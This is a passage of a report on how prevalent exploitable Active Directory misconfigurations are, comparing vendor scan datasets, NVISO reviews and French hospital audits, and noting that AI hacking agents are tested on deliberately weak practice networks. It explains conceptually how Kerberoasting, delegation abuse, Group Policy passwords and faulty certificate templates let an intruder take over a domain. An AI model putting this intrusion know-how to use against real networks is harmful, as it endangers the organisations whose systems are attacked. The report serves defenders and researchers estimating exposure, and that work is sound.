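# How common exploitable Active Directory misconfigurations are in real organisations, and how the networks used to test AI hacking agents compare

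## Active Directory, its common weaknesses and what a prevalence figure can mean

Active Directory (AD) is Microsoft's directory service for Windows networks. It keeps a record of every user account, computer and group in an organisation, along with the permissions that connect them, and checks logins against that record. An employee who logs in once and then opens a mailbox, a shared folder and the payroll system without re-entering a password is usually relying on AD. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), written with the agency's American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes AD as the most widely used product of its kind in enterprise networks worldwide.

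An intruder who controls AD controls nearly everything that depends on it, and can often gain that control without exploiting a software flaw. Most of the 17 techniques in the Australian guide rely on settings, permissions and ordinary features. An exploitable misconfiguration is a setting or permission that lets someone gain rights nobody meant them to have. Administrators can leave one in place for years without noticing, because the network still works.

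Defenders have long asked how many organisations have such errors. The question now matters to AI research too, because researchers test AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks by running tools) on practice networks with deliberate AD weaknesses, such as the public Game of Active Directory (GOAD). An agent's success on these networks indicates how it would perform against real companies only to the extent that those companies have similar weaknesses.

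### Domains, domain controllers and domain admins

The domain is AD's basic administrative unit. A small firm typically has one, while a large firm may have dozens, with trusts between them that let accounts in one domain use resources in another. A domain controller is a server that holds the domain's directory and answers login requests. According to Microsoft's *Active Directory Domain Services Overview*, every writable domain controller keeps a complete copy of that directory. A forest consists of one or more domains, and Microsoft treats it as the organisation's security boundary.

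A domain admin is an account with full control of a domain. Microsoft's *Appendix B*, a reference guide to privileged accounts, calls members of the Domain Admins group "all-powerful within their domains". They administer the directory and, by default, every computer joined to the domain, so they can install software on any workstation, open any file server and give any account new rights. Microsoft advises treating two other groups, Enterprise Admins and the built-in Administrators, as equivalent to Domain Admins. A member of any of the three can gain membership of the other two.

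Domain controllers also store a hash, a scrambled form, of every password in the domain. Someone who copies that database can try to recover the passwords at leisure, and NTLM, an older Windows login protocol, accepts a hash in place of the password. The Australian Signals Directorate regards theft of this database as complete compromise of the domain. The victim has to reset every password in a coordinated way, and may have to build a new domain and destroy the old one. The damage can also reach cloud services, because many organisations connect AD to Microsoft's cloud identity system.

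An attacker who takes over the server that issues certificates, a backup server that holds a copy of the directory, or an account that manages either one can gain control of the domain in a step or two. Practitioners group these servers and accounts with domain admin accounts and call them Tier Zero. Ngo's doctoral thesis, *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026), sets out the two rules that protect Tier Zero in Microsoft's recommended design. An account may control things only in its own tier or below, and an administrator's credentials must never appear on a machine in a lower tier, because Windows can leave them in that machine's memory. An attack path is a chain of permissions, logins and settings that gets round these rules and leads from an ordinary account to Tier Zero.

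### The main families of misconfiguration

By default, anyone with an account can read much of the directory. An intruder with one ordinary employee's stolen password can therefore look up which accounts run services, which groups hold which rights and which computers have unusual settings. The weaknesses below can then give the intruder a password, a right over somebody else's account, or a way to impersonate another user.

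Kerberoasting is a way to recover the passwords of service accounts, which are the accounts that many programs, such as databases, run under. An intruder with any user account can ask AD for a ticket to a service. AD encrypts part of the ticket with a key derived from the service account's password, so the intruder can test guesses against it on their own machine, where no lockout applies. A correct guess gives the intruder all the rights of the service, and some organisations have made their service accounts domain admins. Microsoft (2024) recommends managed service accounts, for which AD sets random 120-character passwords that nobody can realistically guess.

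AS-REP roasting, like Kerberoasting, is a way to guess an account's password, but it targets accounts that don't require pre-authentication. Pre-authentication is a step in Kerberos, AD's main login protocol, that makes users prove they know their password before AD sends them data encrypted with it. Administrators can switch it off for an account that has to work with very old software. Anyone connected to the network, even without an account, can then obtain the encrypted data and use it to guess the password. Pre-authentication is on by default, so intruders find fewer accounts open to AS-REP roasting than to Kerberoasting.

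Some organisations still have passwords in shared policy files. Group Policy is the AD mechanism that applies settings to many computers at once, and until 2014 administrators could also use it to distribute passwords. Every user in the domain can read the files, and the key that decrypts the passwords became public around 2012. Microsoft's 2014 patch stopped administrators from creating new files with passwords but did not remove the existing ones. Administrators have to delete those by hand, and many organisations have never done so.

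Each Windows machine has its own local administrator account, separate from the domain's accounts. If all of an organisation's machines share one local administrator password, an intruder who takes over a single laptop can move to the others, and may find on one of them the credentials of a domain admin who has logged in there. Microsoft's Local Administrator Password Solution (LAPS) gives every machine a different password.

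An attacker can exploit excessive permissions without guessing a password. Every object in AD has a list of who may do what to it. Anyone who can reset an account's password can in effect take over that account, and anyone who can add members to a group can join it. A help-desk group that can reset every user's password can therefore take control of the domain if those users include a domain admin.

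Unconstrained delegation lets a server act on behalf of its users, as a web server does when it fetches a visitor's records from a database. Each user who logs in to the server leaves a ticket that the server can reuse to access any service in that user's name. An attacker who takes over the server can collect these tickets, possibly including a domain admin's. Constrained delegation, the safer form, limits the server to named services.

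Unsafe certificate templates let a user log in as someone else. Active Directory Certificate Services (AD CS) issues digital certificates, which can replace a password at login, and a template sets who may request one and on what terms. The best-known faulty template lets ordinary users request a certificate that is valid for login, choose whose name goes on it, and receive it without anyone's approval. An employee can then get a certificate in a domain admin's name that still works after the real admin changes their password.

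A few of AD's defaults are unsafe. For example, any user can add up to ten computers to the domain unless an administrator lowers the number. A new computer account is harmless alone, but it joins the group of all domain computers and inherits whatever rights the organisation has given that group. If the group may request a powerful certificate, for instance, an intruder can create a computer account and use it to request that certificate.

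### Why the errors accumulate

AD is more than 25 years old, and Microsoft has kept many early defaults so that old systems would keep working. One of these was RC4, a weak cipher that makes Kerberoasting much faster. Microsoft's *Beyond RC4 for Windows authentication* (2025) describes it as "once a staple for compatibility", though a stronger alternative had been available since Windows Server 2008. The default changed in 2026. Under the timetable in Microsoft's *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4* (2026), updates from April make domain controllers assume the stronger cipher for any account without an explicit setting, and updates from July remove the temporary option to switch back. The updates don't change explicit settings, so a domain configured to use RC4 keeps it until somebody removes the setting. Prevalence figures from before 2026 describe a default that up-to-date domains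 no longer have.

Staff turnover adds to the build-up of old permissions, because new staff hesitate to remove permissions that nobody can explain. Kohler (2021), in *Active Directory Attack Paths*, estimates that most administrators stay in the job for two to five years, and that a ten-year-old directory may therefore have passed through four or five teams, though his range implies two to five. Mergers have the same effect all at once, because the buyer links its directory to the acquired company's and combines two sets of half-remembered exceptions.

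The permissions are also very hard to see. Groups can contain other groups, so a right that an administrator gives to one team may reach hundreds of people through memberships that no single screen displays. Kohler says that even finding out who has administrator rights on a given computer can take painstaking work with AD's built-in tools. He has a commercial interest in stressing the difficulty, because he is chief product officer at SpecterOps, which sells BloodHound Enterprise, a product that maps these relationships. But the Australian Signals Directorate, which has no commercial interest, makes the same complaint and adds that intruders sometimes understand an organisation's AD better than the organisation does.

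Knowing about a weakness does not get it fixed either. Zorz (2026), in *Why Active Directory weaknesses stay open for years*, interviewed David Fuhr, whose firm intcube ran a 12-week hardening programme for local governments. The organisers planned for 10 to 15 municipalities, but 27 joined. Many already had audit reports of up to 150 pages, which in Fuhr's experience nobody reads through, and the typical IT team had one or two administrators with many other duties. Fuhr sells the group programme he recommends, but the administrators would have the same workload without it. In larger organisations, a network scan typically finds thousands of weaknesses, as Ngo notes, and administrators have to check whether the business depends on a permission before changing it.

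### Four claims behind one phrase

"Vulnerable to Active Directory attack" can mean any of four things, each with its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Usual evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A risky setting is present | A configuration scan | Whether anyone could gain control through it |
| A chain to Tier Zero exists on paper | A graph of permissions and logins | Whether every step works in practice |
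| A tester followed such a chain | A penetration test | Whether a real intruder would find it, and escape notice |
| An intruder followed such a chain | An incident investigation | How many organisations had the same weakness and no intruder |

Kerberoasting shows that a risky setting does not always give an attacker a usable path. Shamir (2025), in *Is Kerberoasting Still a Risk When AES-256 Kerberos Encryption Is Enabled?*, calls it "fundamentally a weak password problem". A modern graphics processor can try billions of keys per second against an RC4 ticket but only thousands against one that uses AES-256, the current standard. The cipher makes little difference, though, to a password like "12345", which can be cracked at once under either, or to a long random one, which resists cracking under both. A scanner that reads the directory can count the service accounts and list the ciphers they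 allow, but it cannot read the passwords, which determine whether the attack succeeds. Shamir, who also works for SpecterOps, reports that the firm regularly finds service accounts with passwords that weak, but gives no count.

Marlow Furniture, an invented company, illustrates how much the four claims can differ. It has 1,200 user accounts in two domains. A consultant scans both and reports six risky settings, the most serious being a domain admin account open to Kerberoasting. That account has a random 40-character password, so the finding can't be exploited in practice.

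Next, the company maps its permissions. The graph contains a path to Tier Zero for 300 of the 1,200 users. All 300 belong, through two layers of nested groups, to a group that can reset a server administrator's password. A domain admin was logged in to that administrator's server when the mapping software ran, but logged out an hour later and has not used the server since. The last step of the path is therefore gone, although the graph still includes it.

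Marlow then hires a penetration tester, who starts with an ordinary employee's account (known as assumed breach). Her contract forbids her to reset the passwords of live accounts, so she does not use the mapped path. On the third day she guesses the password of a forgotten service account in the other domain. That account administers the backup server, which holds a copy of the directory, and she uses the copy to take control of the domain. The mapping software had shown no path from ordinary users to that account because it had no data showing that the password was weak.

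The following spring, a criminal gang logs in with an employee's stolen password. It copies the personnel files the employee has permission to open, demands a ransom and leaves. Investigators find no sign that the gang tried to attack Active Directory.

So Marlow has six risky settings, a mapped path for a quarter of its users, one path that a tester followed, and no intruder in Tier Zero. In reports based on these same facts, a vendor could count the company as critically exposed, and an insurer could count its breach as one in which AD played no part.

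The opposite mismatch is also possible. A domain with a clean scan can still be compromised through a guessed password, and a tester's failure to reach Tier Zero in a week shows only that one person could not do it in that time under the contract's rules.

### Denominators

A prevalence figure is a fraction, and much of the confusion in this field comes from its denominator. If Marlow has an unsafe certificate template in one of its two domains, the template is present in 50% of the domains and 100% of the organisations. With more companies the gap can widen. If one group has 18 domains, all with a certain fault, and two small firms have one sound domain each, then 90% of the domains and 33% of the organisations have the fault. When the figure is a share of users, a single careless permission for a group that contains all the staff can raise it from near zero to 100%.

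The population a figure describes can also change as people repeat it. This happens in the opening pages of Ngo's thesis, which is about algorithms for removing attack paths and quotes prevalence figures only as motivation. Ngo writes in the introduction that up to 90% of Fortune 500 companies use AD, but in the abstract that up to 90% of all companies do. Similarly, the introduction reports AD exploitation in about 90% of the breaches that the security firm Mandiant investigates, while the abstract reports it in nine out of ten cyberattacks. Most attacks fail or stop early, and few victims hire Mandiant, so these two claims describe very different sets of incidents. Ngo also cites reports that penetration testers fully compromised up to 82% of assessed networks and that about 70% of users in surveyed networks had a path to Tier Zero. These two figures measure different things in different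 populations.

Ngo also cites a Microsoft figure that 88% of enterprises hit by a cyberattack were not following good AD practice. This is evidence that poor practice invites attack only if poor practice is less common among enterprises overall, and the figure doesn't include that overall rate. If 88% of all enterprises neglect good practice, they were hit no more often than the rest. If only half do, they were hit about seven times as often, because two groups of equal size produced 88% and 12% of the victims.

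The share of domains with "at least one" weakness can also mislead, because it rises with the number of weaknesses checked. If 20 unrelated weaknesses are each present in 5% of domains, the share with at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 40 such weaknesses on the checklist it is 87%, although no domain has become less secure. Real weaknesses tend to cluster in the same neglected domains, so the true rise would be smaller, but a scanner with more checks will still report a higher share of affected domains. Larger companies are also more likely to have at least one weakness, because a thousand service accounts give many more chances of a bad password than ten.

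### Selection bias

The remaining difficulty is selection bias. Nobody has drawn organisations at random from a register and examined their directories. Researchers count the organisations they can reach, which differ from the rest in ways that affect the result, and a larger sample does not remove this bias.

In his article, Kohler says new customers kept asking whether other companies' networks were as bad as theirs, and he answered: "Yes, it's this bad for everyone". His evidence came from companies that had installed BloodHound Enterprise in the three months or so since its launch. Their networks may have been worse than average, if they bought it because they already suspected trouble, or better, if they were the companies with a security budget and staff who cared. Without data on companies that did not buy it, nobody can tell which.

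Government figures avoid the commercial motive, but they also come from a selected set of networks. In a 2023 list of the ten most common misconfigurations, NSA and CISA, the American signals intelligence agency and its civilian counterpart for cyber defence, write that their assessment teams "regularly find" insecure certificate services. The teams had assessed many networks in the Department of Defense and the federal civilian government, among others (NSA, 2023), so the list is good evidence that the problem recurs in large public networks. But "regularly" can't be converted into a share of networks, and a finding about American federal agencies may not hold for a private company.

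Each way of collecting evidence has its own bias. Incident investigators see only organisations that suffered a breach, noticed it and called for help. Penetration testers see those that paid for a test, sometimes because a regulator or an insurer required one. The publisher's commercial interest adds another bias, because a firm that sells the remedy decides which settings count as critical and which of its many figures goes into the headline. A vendor's figure can still be accurate for its own sample, but extending it to "most organisations" requires a separate argument.

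The 27 municipalities in Fuhr's programme had volunteered, and by his account they already knew that their AD needed work. A prevalence figure based on them would describe municipalities willing to give twelve weeks to the problem. The programme grew out of a statewide security audit, and a figure based on every municipality in that audit would be a better guide to local government in the state.

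## Configuration scans: how often each weakness is present

Most of the evidence on how often individual AD weaknesses occur comes from configuration scans. A scan takes minutes and applies the same tests to every domain, so a firm that keeps its results can combine them across hundreds of networks. Each scan shows only that a risky setting is present, which is the weakest claim one can make about a domain. But the combined results give a separate frequency for each weakness, which penetration testers and incident investigators rarely publish.

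### How PingCastle reads a directory

The two largest counts in this section come from PingCastle, a scanner owned by Netwrix. The Australian Signals Directorate lists it among the tools that can help an organisation understand its own AD. PingCastle reads a domain's users, groups, computers, policies and trusts, and compares them with a list of rules. According to Netwrix's *PingCastle Standard and Basic User Guide*, most checks need only an account with no special privileges, so an intruder with a stolen password can run those checks too. Netwrix acknowledges that attackers have used PingCastle for reconnaissance, and some antivirus products flag it for that reason.

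Many of the rules are yes-or-no tests. PingCastle's pre-authentication rule, for example, is triggered if at least one account has pre-authentication switched off, so a domain with one such account counts the same as a domain with 500. The frequencies below are therefore shares of domains with at least one case.

Each rule also carries points, which PingCastle adds up in four categories: stale objects, privileged accounts, trusts and anomalies. It caps each category at 100 and takes the worst of the four as the domain's overall score. In PingCastle's *Healthcheck analysis* (2026), a sample report, the domain scores 53 for stale objects but 100 overall, because another category reached 100.

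The points do not reflect how easily an intruder could take over the domain. In the rule list from PingCastle (2024), an account without pre-authentication adds 5 points and 30 inactive computers add 30. A company with 30 old laptops still in its directory would get six times the penalty of a company with an account that anyone on the network could attack and whose password is "12345". An average score is therefore a poor guide to exposure. The same caution applies to scores from Purple Knight, a rival scanner. Semperis (2025) reported an average Purple Knight score of 61 out of 100, down from 72 in 2023.

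PingCastle doesn't attempt any attack, so it doesn't test whether security software on the laptops and servers would stop an intruder, or whether an intruder could combine two weaknesses in the same domain. It also can't read passwords, so it would count the 40-character one at Marlow Furniture in full, even though that password is harmless. It can find accounts that are allowed to have an empty password, but it can't tell whether they have one.

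Some checks are also less reliable when the scan runs with ordinary rights. PingCastle has to read the permissions on the certificate server to confirm that users can request a certificate from a faulty template. Netwrix recommends a privileged mode for this, and for checking whether a domain controller has the patch for MS17-010, the Windows flaw that the WannaCry worm exploited in 2017.

### InfoGuard's 250 domains

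The most useful published count comes from InfoGuard Labs, the research group of a Swiss security firm. It analysed 250 PingCastle reports, each covering one domain, and counted the domains with each finding. The article is undated but cites work from October 2023. The percentages here are calculated from InfoGuard's counts.

| Finding | Domains (of 250) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No separate password policy for service accounts | 240 | 96.0% |
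| An administrator account that servers may impersonate through delegation | 232 | 92.8% |
| Administrator passwords more than three years old | 198 | 79.2% |
| Ordinary users can add computers to the domain | 171 | 68.4% |
| Service accounts with never-expiring passwords among the domain admins | 158 | 63.2% |
| Print spooler reachable on a domain controller | 140 | 56.0% |
| Accounts allowed to have an empty password | 110 | 44.0% |
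| Accounts that use DES, an obsolete cipher | 103 | 41.2% |
| An administrator account open to Kerberoasting | 95 | 38.0% |
| Recoverable passwords in Group Policy files | 47 | 18.8% |
| A domain controller owned by someone outside the top administrator groups | 42 | 16.8% |
| A login certificate whose requester can choose the name on it | 24 | 9.6% |
| A certificate template that anyone can modify | 19 | 7.6% |
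| An account without pre-authentication | 19 | 7.6% |
| Dangerous Windows privileges granted to everyone | 13 | 5.2% |
| An administrator account without pre-authentication | 4 | 1.6% |
| A domain controller without the MS17-010 patch | 2 | 0.8% |

The figures for service accounts matter most because they concern a short route to full control. In 38% of the domains, an administrator account was open to Kerberoasting, and almost none of the domains had a policy requiring long passwords for service accounts. InfoGuard says service accounts often have weak passwords but gives no count, so the share of domains in which the attack would succeed is unknown but below 38%.

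The Group Policy figure is more reliable, because PingCastle recovers the actual passwords. Nearly one domain in five still had Group Policy files containing passwords, years after Microsoft's 2014 patch. Some of the passwords may be out of date, but InfoGuard treats every affected account as compromised. It also cites a report that APT29, a Russian espionage group, searched for these files during intrusions.

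Ordinary users could add computers to 68% of the domains, as Microsoft's default allows. Administrators had changed the default in the rest. One InfoGuard customer called the firm after noticing two computers in its directory that did not fit its naming scheme. A published exploit had created them. It depends on this default and, where it works, gives an ordinary user administrative rights.

Domain controller ownership gets less attention, but InfoGuard Labs found domain controllers with the wrong owner in 42 domains. When one person joins a server to the domain and a colleague later promotes it to a domain controller, the first person can remain its owner. An owner can change an object's permissions, so anyone who controls that person's account may be able to take over the domain. PingCastle reports the owner's name, but an administrator has to check whether the account is in use.

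The table omits one InfoGuard figure that looks mislabelled. The firm reports never-expiring passwords "in the domain admin group" in 245 domains, but it also reports 158 domains for what should be the same condition. The explanation beside the 245 repeats PingCastle's text for a broader rule that covers every account in the domain, so 245 is probably the count for that rule.

### Which way the sample is biased

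InfoGuard's reports came from incident response cases, where the client has been attacked, and compromise assessments, which search for traces of an intruder, usually in a network where nobody has confirmed one. Neither group is representative of companies in general.

The incident cases probably make the figures too high, because weak domains are more likely to end up in the sample, especially those with weaknesses that give an intruder control. A company that confines an intruder to one laptop may clean up by itself, while one that loses its whole domain calls in a firm like InfoGuard. The bias is unlikely to come from intruders choosing weak domains, since they can't see a company's AD settings before they get in.

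To see how much this bias could matter, suppose a weakness is present in a share *p* of all domains, and domains with it are *r* times as likely as others to enter the sample. The share in the sample is then *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*). If *r* is 2, a sample share of 38% for Kerberoasting corresponds to a true share of about 23%, and 7.6% for missing pre-authentication corresponds to about 4%. The 92.8% for administrators open to delegation would fall only to about 87%. Nobody has measured *r*, but even a fairly strong bias would not change which weaknesses are common and which are rare.

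Other effects push InfoGuard's figures down. Companies that pay for a compromise assessment take security seriously, so their domains may be better configured than average. Responders who scan a domain after emergency repairs will miss whatever the client has just fixed. InfoGuard does not publish separate figures for attack victims and assessment clients, so we can't tell how much the two groups differ. On balance, its figures for weaknesses that help an intruder take over a domain are more likely to be too high than too low.

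Sampling error is smaller. If the 250 domains were a random sample, the 38% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, and the 7.6% would be compatible with a true share between 5% and 12%. Several of the domains may also belong to the same organisation, which would reduce the effective sample size.

### The PingCastle benchmark

Netwrix's *Active Directory Benchmark* is a far larger dataset, covering 44,561 domains in 193 countries, with an average of about 2,200 users per domain. It was last refreshed on 8 August 2025. The data come from people who ran PingCastle and submitted the results. Netwrix lists counts for ten rules, and the table compares four of them with InfoGuard's results.

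| What the rule detects | Domains | Share | InfoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can ask servers who is connected to them | 44,589 | 100.1% | – |
| An optional check on newly created directory objects is off | 44,252 | 99.3% | – |
| Some account has a never-expiring password | 44,059 | 98.9% | 98.0% |
| No separate password policy for service accounts | 43,785 | 98.3% | 96.0% |
| A compatibility group for very old systems includes every user | 38,747 | 87.0% | – |
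| Every user can add entries to the network's address book (DNS) | 38,233 | 85.8% | – |
| Logging of PowerShell, Windows' scripting tool, is incomplete | 37,966 | 85.2% | 92.4% |
| Administrators are missing from a group with extra login protection | 37,446 | 84.0% | – |
| An administrator account can be delegated | 34,687 | 77.8% | 92.8% |
| Logging on domain controllers is incomplete | 33,803 | 75.9% | – |

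Nearly all of these are default settings, or optional protections that administrators have not switched on. Incomplete logging makes an intruder harder to detect but gives nobody new rights. Querying a server for its connected users helps an intruder find where administrators are logged in, but the intruder still has to take over that machine. None of the ten makes an ordinary user a domain admin without some further weakness.

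Almost any directory will fail at least one check on a list with rules like these. In PortSwigger's *Misconfigurations in most Active Directory environments create serious security holes, researchers find*, two SpecterOps researchers said in 2021 that almost every installation they had examined over a decade had "some kind of misconfiguration issue". Their claim is plausible given the benchmark, but it does not show that almost every installation has a route to domain admin.

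The benchmark also provides a partial check on InfoGuard's sample. The datasets agree to within three percentage points on the two password rules, assuming InfoGuard's 245 is a count for the broader rule. InfoGuard's domains are 7 points worse on PowerShell logging and 15 points worse on delegable administrators. This could be because InfoGuard's clients are somewhat less well protected than PingCastle's users, who cared enough to run an audit, or it could come from differences in date, country or size of domain. The comparison covers none of the weaknesses that lead directly to control, so it can't show how much InfoGuard's sample overstates how common those are.

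The benchmark's count for its most common rule, 44,589, is 28 more than its total number of domains. Either Netwrix counted some domains twice or it took the counts and the total at different times. The discrepancy is tiny, but nobody outside Netwrix can tell which happened or whether it affects the other rules. Netwrix labels the page experimental and calls it a sample report "for demonstration only". A separate Netwrix product page gives different coverage, with more than 20,000 domains in 46 countries.

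The published list is also too short to support many conclusions. Its ten rules appear in descending order, so they are presumably the most common, and every other rule would then apply to at most 76% of domains. Netwrix must also have frequencies for Kerberoasting, certificate templates and Group Policy passwords across tens of thousands of domains, but the page does not show them. The company also has a commercial interest in the results, since PingCastle's *Methodology* describes the free scan as the starting point for Netwrix's paid directory security products.

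### Delegation and the print spooler

InfoGuard counts administrators whose identity a server could reuse, but not the servers set up to do so. *Most common Active Directory misconfigurations and default settings* (2023), by the Belgian security firm NVISO, summarises reviews of about 40 companies over two years. More than 25% of the companies had at least one machine with unconstrained delegation, a setting that allows this reuse, and almost all had at least one privileged account that could be delegated. In 75%, the print spooler was running on at least one domain controller.

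The spooler, the Windows service that manages printing, runs by default. An intruder can use it to make a domain controller connect to another machine. If the intruder controls that machine and it has unconstrained delegation, the domain controller leaves a reusable ticket there, which is enough to take over the domain. This attack needs both settings, and NVISO does not publish how many companies have both. If exactly 25% had the delegation setting and 75% had the spooler running, the overlap could be anywhere from 0% to 25%, and would be about 19% if the two were unrelated. Even companies with both are safe from this attack until an intruder controls a machine with unconstrained delegation.

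NVISO reports the spooler weakness in 75% of companies, and InfoGuard reports it in 56% of domains. The company figure can be higher even if the weakness is equally common, because a company counts as affected if any of its domains is. For example, if every company had two domains, and each domain had an independent 50% chance of running the spooler on a domain controller, 50% of domains and 75% of companies would be affected.

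Silverfort's *The Identity Underground Report* uses a third unit, the share of accounts. It reports that 12% of administrator accounts have unconstrained delegation, drawing on what the vendor describes as hundreds of live production environments. A share of accounts gives little indication of how many companies are affected.

NVISO also looked at the KRBTGT account, whose password protects every Kerberos ticket in the domain. Someone who steals its hash can forge tickets for any user until the organisation has changed the password twice. An old password therefore lets an intruder who has already taken over the domain come back, though it doesn't help them get in the first time. NVISO recommends changing the password every six to twelve months. Across 25 audits, companies changed it every 1,855 days on average, or about once every five years. Two companies had left it for more than 5,500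 days. Without them, the average would be at most about 1,540 days, so the long interval is not just the result of two extreme cases.

### Certificate services

Published estimates for certificate services differ by a factor of three or four. InfoGuard found a template that anyone could modify in 7.6% of domains, and one that let the requester choose any name for a login certificate in 9.6%. Microsoft's *Securing AD CS* (Nachshon, 2023) estimated that 30–40% of environments had at least one exploitable misconfiguration of the highest severity, but gave no sample size or method. The article announced a Microsoft product that detects these faults.

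Much of the gap may arise because Microsoft's estimate covers only organisations that use AD CS, whereas InfoGuard's 250 domains include those without it. InfoGuard's two findings may overlap, so between 24 and 43 of its domains had at least one of them. InfoGuard does not report how many of the 250 domains used AD CS. If half did, the rate among them would be between 19% and 34%, and the upper end would fall within Microsoft's range.

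The definitions also differ. Nachshon discusses faulty templates and faults in the certificate server itself, such as a setting that lets requesters choose the name on any certificate. This longer list raises the share with at least one fault. Microsoft's product is stricter in one respect, because it reports a faulty template only if some server offers it. The two sources suggest that roughly one domain in ten has one of the two template faults in InfoGuard's list, and that the rate among organisations with AD CS is considerably higher. The 30–40% figure is an informed guess from a company with unusually wide access to data.

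These faults persist partly because software suppliers have recommended them. A SpecterOps researcher searched the web for installation guides that told administrators to create dangerous settings. The resulting article, *RTFM* (2026), lists 23 documents from 16 suppliers, including Cisco, Citrix and Oracle. Most often, following the guide created an unsafe certificate template. Some suppliers corrected their guides within a month, but seven had not fully corrected theirs when the article appeared. Correcting a guide also doesn't fix the settings of customers who have already followed it.

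A new, carefully maintained network can therefore have a fault usually associated with neglect. One of the guides told administrators to give every computer in the domain broad rights over user accounts, including the right to reset passwords. In the 68% of InfoGuard's domains where any user can add a computer, following that guide would in effect have given those rights to every user. SpecterOps writes that certificate faults "remain common" among its clients but gives no percentage. The 23 documents don't show how many organisations followed them.

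### Newer scans and the missing figure for local passwords

The newer publications add little precision. Lepide's *The State of Identity and Data Security 2026* (2026) uses technical assessments of ten organisations, all of which had asked Lepide for one. Nine had accounts with passwords that never expire, and seven had service accounts with elevated rights that needed closer control. Both results fit InfoGuard's, but the sample is so small that the password result is compatible with a true share from about 56% to nearly 100%.

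Lepide also reports that in eight of the ten organisations, users had gained administrator rights indirectly, through nested groups. In one organisation, 83% of the privileged accounts had their rights this way. InfoGuard's list has no equivalent, and a company that checks only the direct members of its administrator groups would miss these accounts. Lepide says its sample is not representative, but its press release claimed that 79% of the organisations assessed had users with excessive permissions, which is impossible with a sample of ten.

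Kha, an identity security architect at Semperis, ranks the ten most common risks in the firm's 2025 assessments. They include unsafe certificate templates, unconstrained delegation, privileged accounts open to Kerberoasting, and the right of ordinary users to add computers. The list is good evidence that these problems still existed in 2025, but it has no counts, so it can't show whether they had become less common since InfoGuard's reports.

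None of these publishers gives a frequency for shared local administrator passwords. InfoGuard's responders often find weak passwords on local administrator accounts, and PingCastle can check whether an organisation uses LAPS, Microsoft's remedy for shared passwords. But InfoGuard publishes no count for LAPS, and the benchmark's ten rules don't include the LAPS check. A count would also be hard to interpret, because some organisations without LAPS use another product for the same purpose, and some with LAPS may not use it on every machine.

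### Near-universal, common and rare weaknesses

Three weaknesses are nearly universal: accounts with passwords that never expire, no password policy for service accounts, and administrator accounts that servers may impersonate. Each appears in more than 90% of InfoGuard's domains, and the benchmark's figure for each is at least 78%. They make other attacks easier or more damaging, but none of them alone gives an intruder control.

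A middle group of weaknesses are each present in between a quarter and three-quarters of domains or organisations. They include ordinary users being allowed to add computers to the domain, service accounts among the domain admins, the print spooler running on domain controllers, administrator accounts open to Kerberoasting and, near the bottom of the range, unconstrained delegation. Most of these are dangerous only when a second condition is also met. Kerberoasting is the most serious of them because the only other condition it needs is a weak password.

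Recoverable Group Policy passwords and domain controllers with the wrong owner are less common, at just under 20% of InfoGuard's domains. The two certificate faults and accounts without pre-authentication each occur in fewer than 10%. The certificate faults are considerably more common among organisations that use certificate services. Administrators without pre-authentication and domain controllers vulnerable to MS17-010 are rare, at under 2%.

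Weaknesses that give an intruder control directly are thus mostly less common than those that only help, but it is not rare for a domain to have at least one. Between 38% and 82% of InfoGuard's domains had at least one of five such weaknesses: Kerberoastable administrators, Group Policy passwords, the two certificate faults and accounts without pre-authentication. The share would be 38% if every domain with any of the other four also had a Kerberoastable administrator, and 82% if no domain had more than one of the five. It would be about 61% if the weaknesses were unrelated, and lower if they clustered in neglected domains. InfoGuard published only totals for each weakness, so its data can't narrow the range. Some of the domains counted would also turn out to have passwords too strong to crack.

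## Repeated state audits: the directories of French hospitals

A French hospital programme comes closer to measuring a whole sector over time than vendors' scan collections, which are snapshots of whichever domains the vendor happened to receive scans from. In 2024 the state offered to pay hospitals that audited their directories every two months with a government tool and brought them up to a minimum standard. The organisers knew how many hospitals were eligible, so they could report results as a share of that total. They have no product to sell, but a ministry that has spent public money on a programme has an interest in reporting that it worked.

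### ANSSI's audit service and its five levels

ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, offers an audit service called Active Directory Security (ADS). An administrator runs its collector, ORADAD, on a machine in the domain. An account without privileges is enough to run it, according to *ORADAD et Purple knight*, a note from the French research network RAISIN. ORADAD copies the directory's accounts, privileged groups, permissions and trusts, and the shared policy files. The administrator uploads the data to ANSSI and gets a report back. ADS gives security managers dashboards and administrators detailed recommendations, according to the Ministère de la Culture's *Fiche Sécurité du numérique*.

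ANSSI's *Rapport d’activité 2025* gives a figure of 84,762 automated audit reports for the year. This includes reports from SILENE, ANSSI's scanner for systems exposed to the internet, as well as from the directory audit service. One directory can also produce many reports a year, so the figure is not a count of directories.

Each check in ADS belongs to one of five levels, and a directory reaches a level only by passing every check at the levels below. A directory at level 1 therefore still has at least one of the faults that ANSSI considers most serious, even if it passes every other check. *Applied Cybersecurity in Healthcare* (Le Ble, 2025), a master's thesis about one hospital's repairs, gives examples. Level 1 faults include dangerous permissions on domain controllers, badly configured delegation and privileged accounts whose passwords never expire. Level 2 covers weak password rules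 and accounts that still use the obsolete DES cipher. Level 3 covers objects with the wrong owner and privileged accounts outside Protected Users, a group with extra login protection. Levels 4 and 5 require a strict separation of administrators' accounts by tier.

These audits partly overlap with the PingCastle datasets, since PingCastle labels some of its rules with ANSSI's identifiers. But a level rates the whole directory, and some level 1 faults, such as never-expiring passwords, don't give an intruder control by themselves. The share of hospitals at level 1 is therefore higher than the share that an intruder could easily take over.

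### What hospitals had to do to be paid

The first part of the hospital programme, CaRE (*Cybersécurité accélération et Résilience des Établissements*), dealt with directories and internet exposure. The health ministry's digital office, the Délégation ministérielle au numérique en santé, gives the reasons in its briefing *Programme CaRE Cybersécurité accélération et Résilience des Etablissements* (2024). Reviews of past attacks had found that systems exposed to the internet were one of the main ways into hospital networks, and that intruders then gained high privileges and spread mainly through the directory.

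To qualify, a hospital had to run an ADS audit every two months and score at least 2 on the last two. The ministry's office noted in the same briefing that ANSSI recommends aiming for 3. Hospitals also had to audit their internet exposure and show no critical vulnerability in the last two of those audits, run a crisis exercise, assess their own security maturity and calculate the share of their budget that goes to IT. The state then reimbursed their costs up to a ceiling. The budget was €65 million, or about €55,000 for each candidate. For a small follow-up round, the Délégation ministérielle au numérique en santé's *Webinaire de présentation Domaine 1 Bis* (2026) gives the ADS audit interval as 60 days on average, with no gap longer than 100 days.

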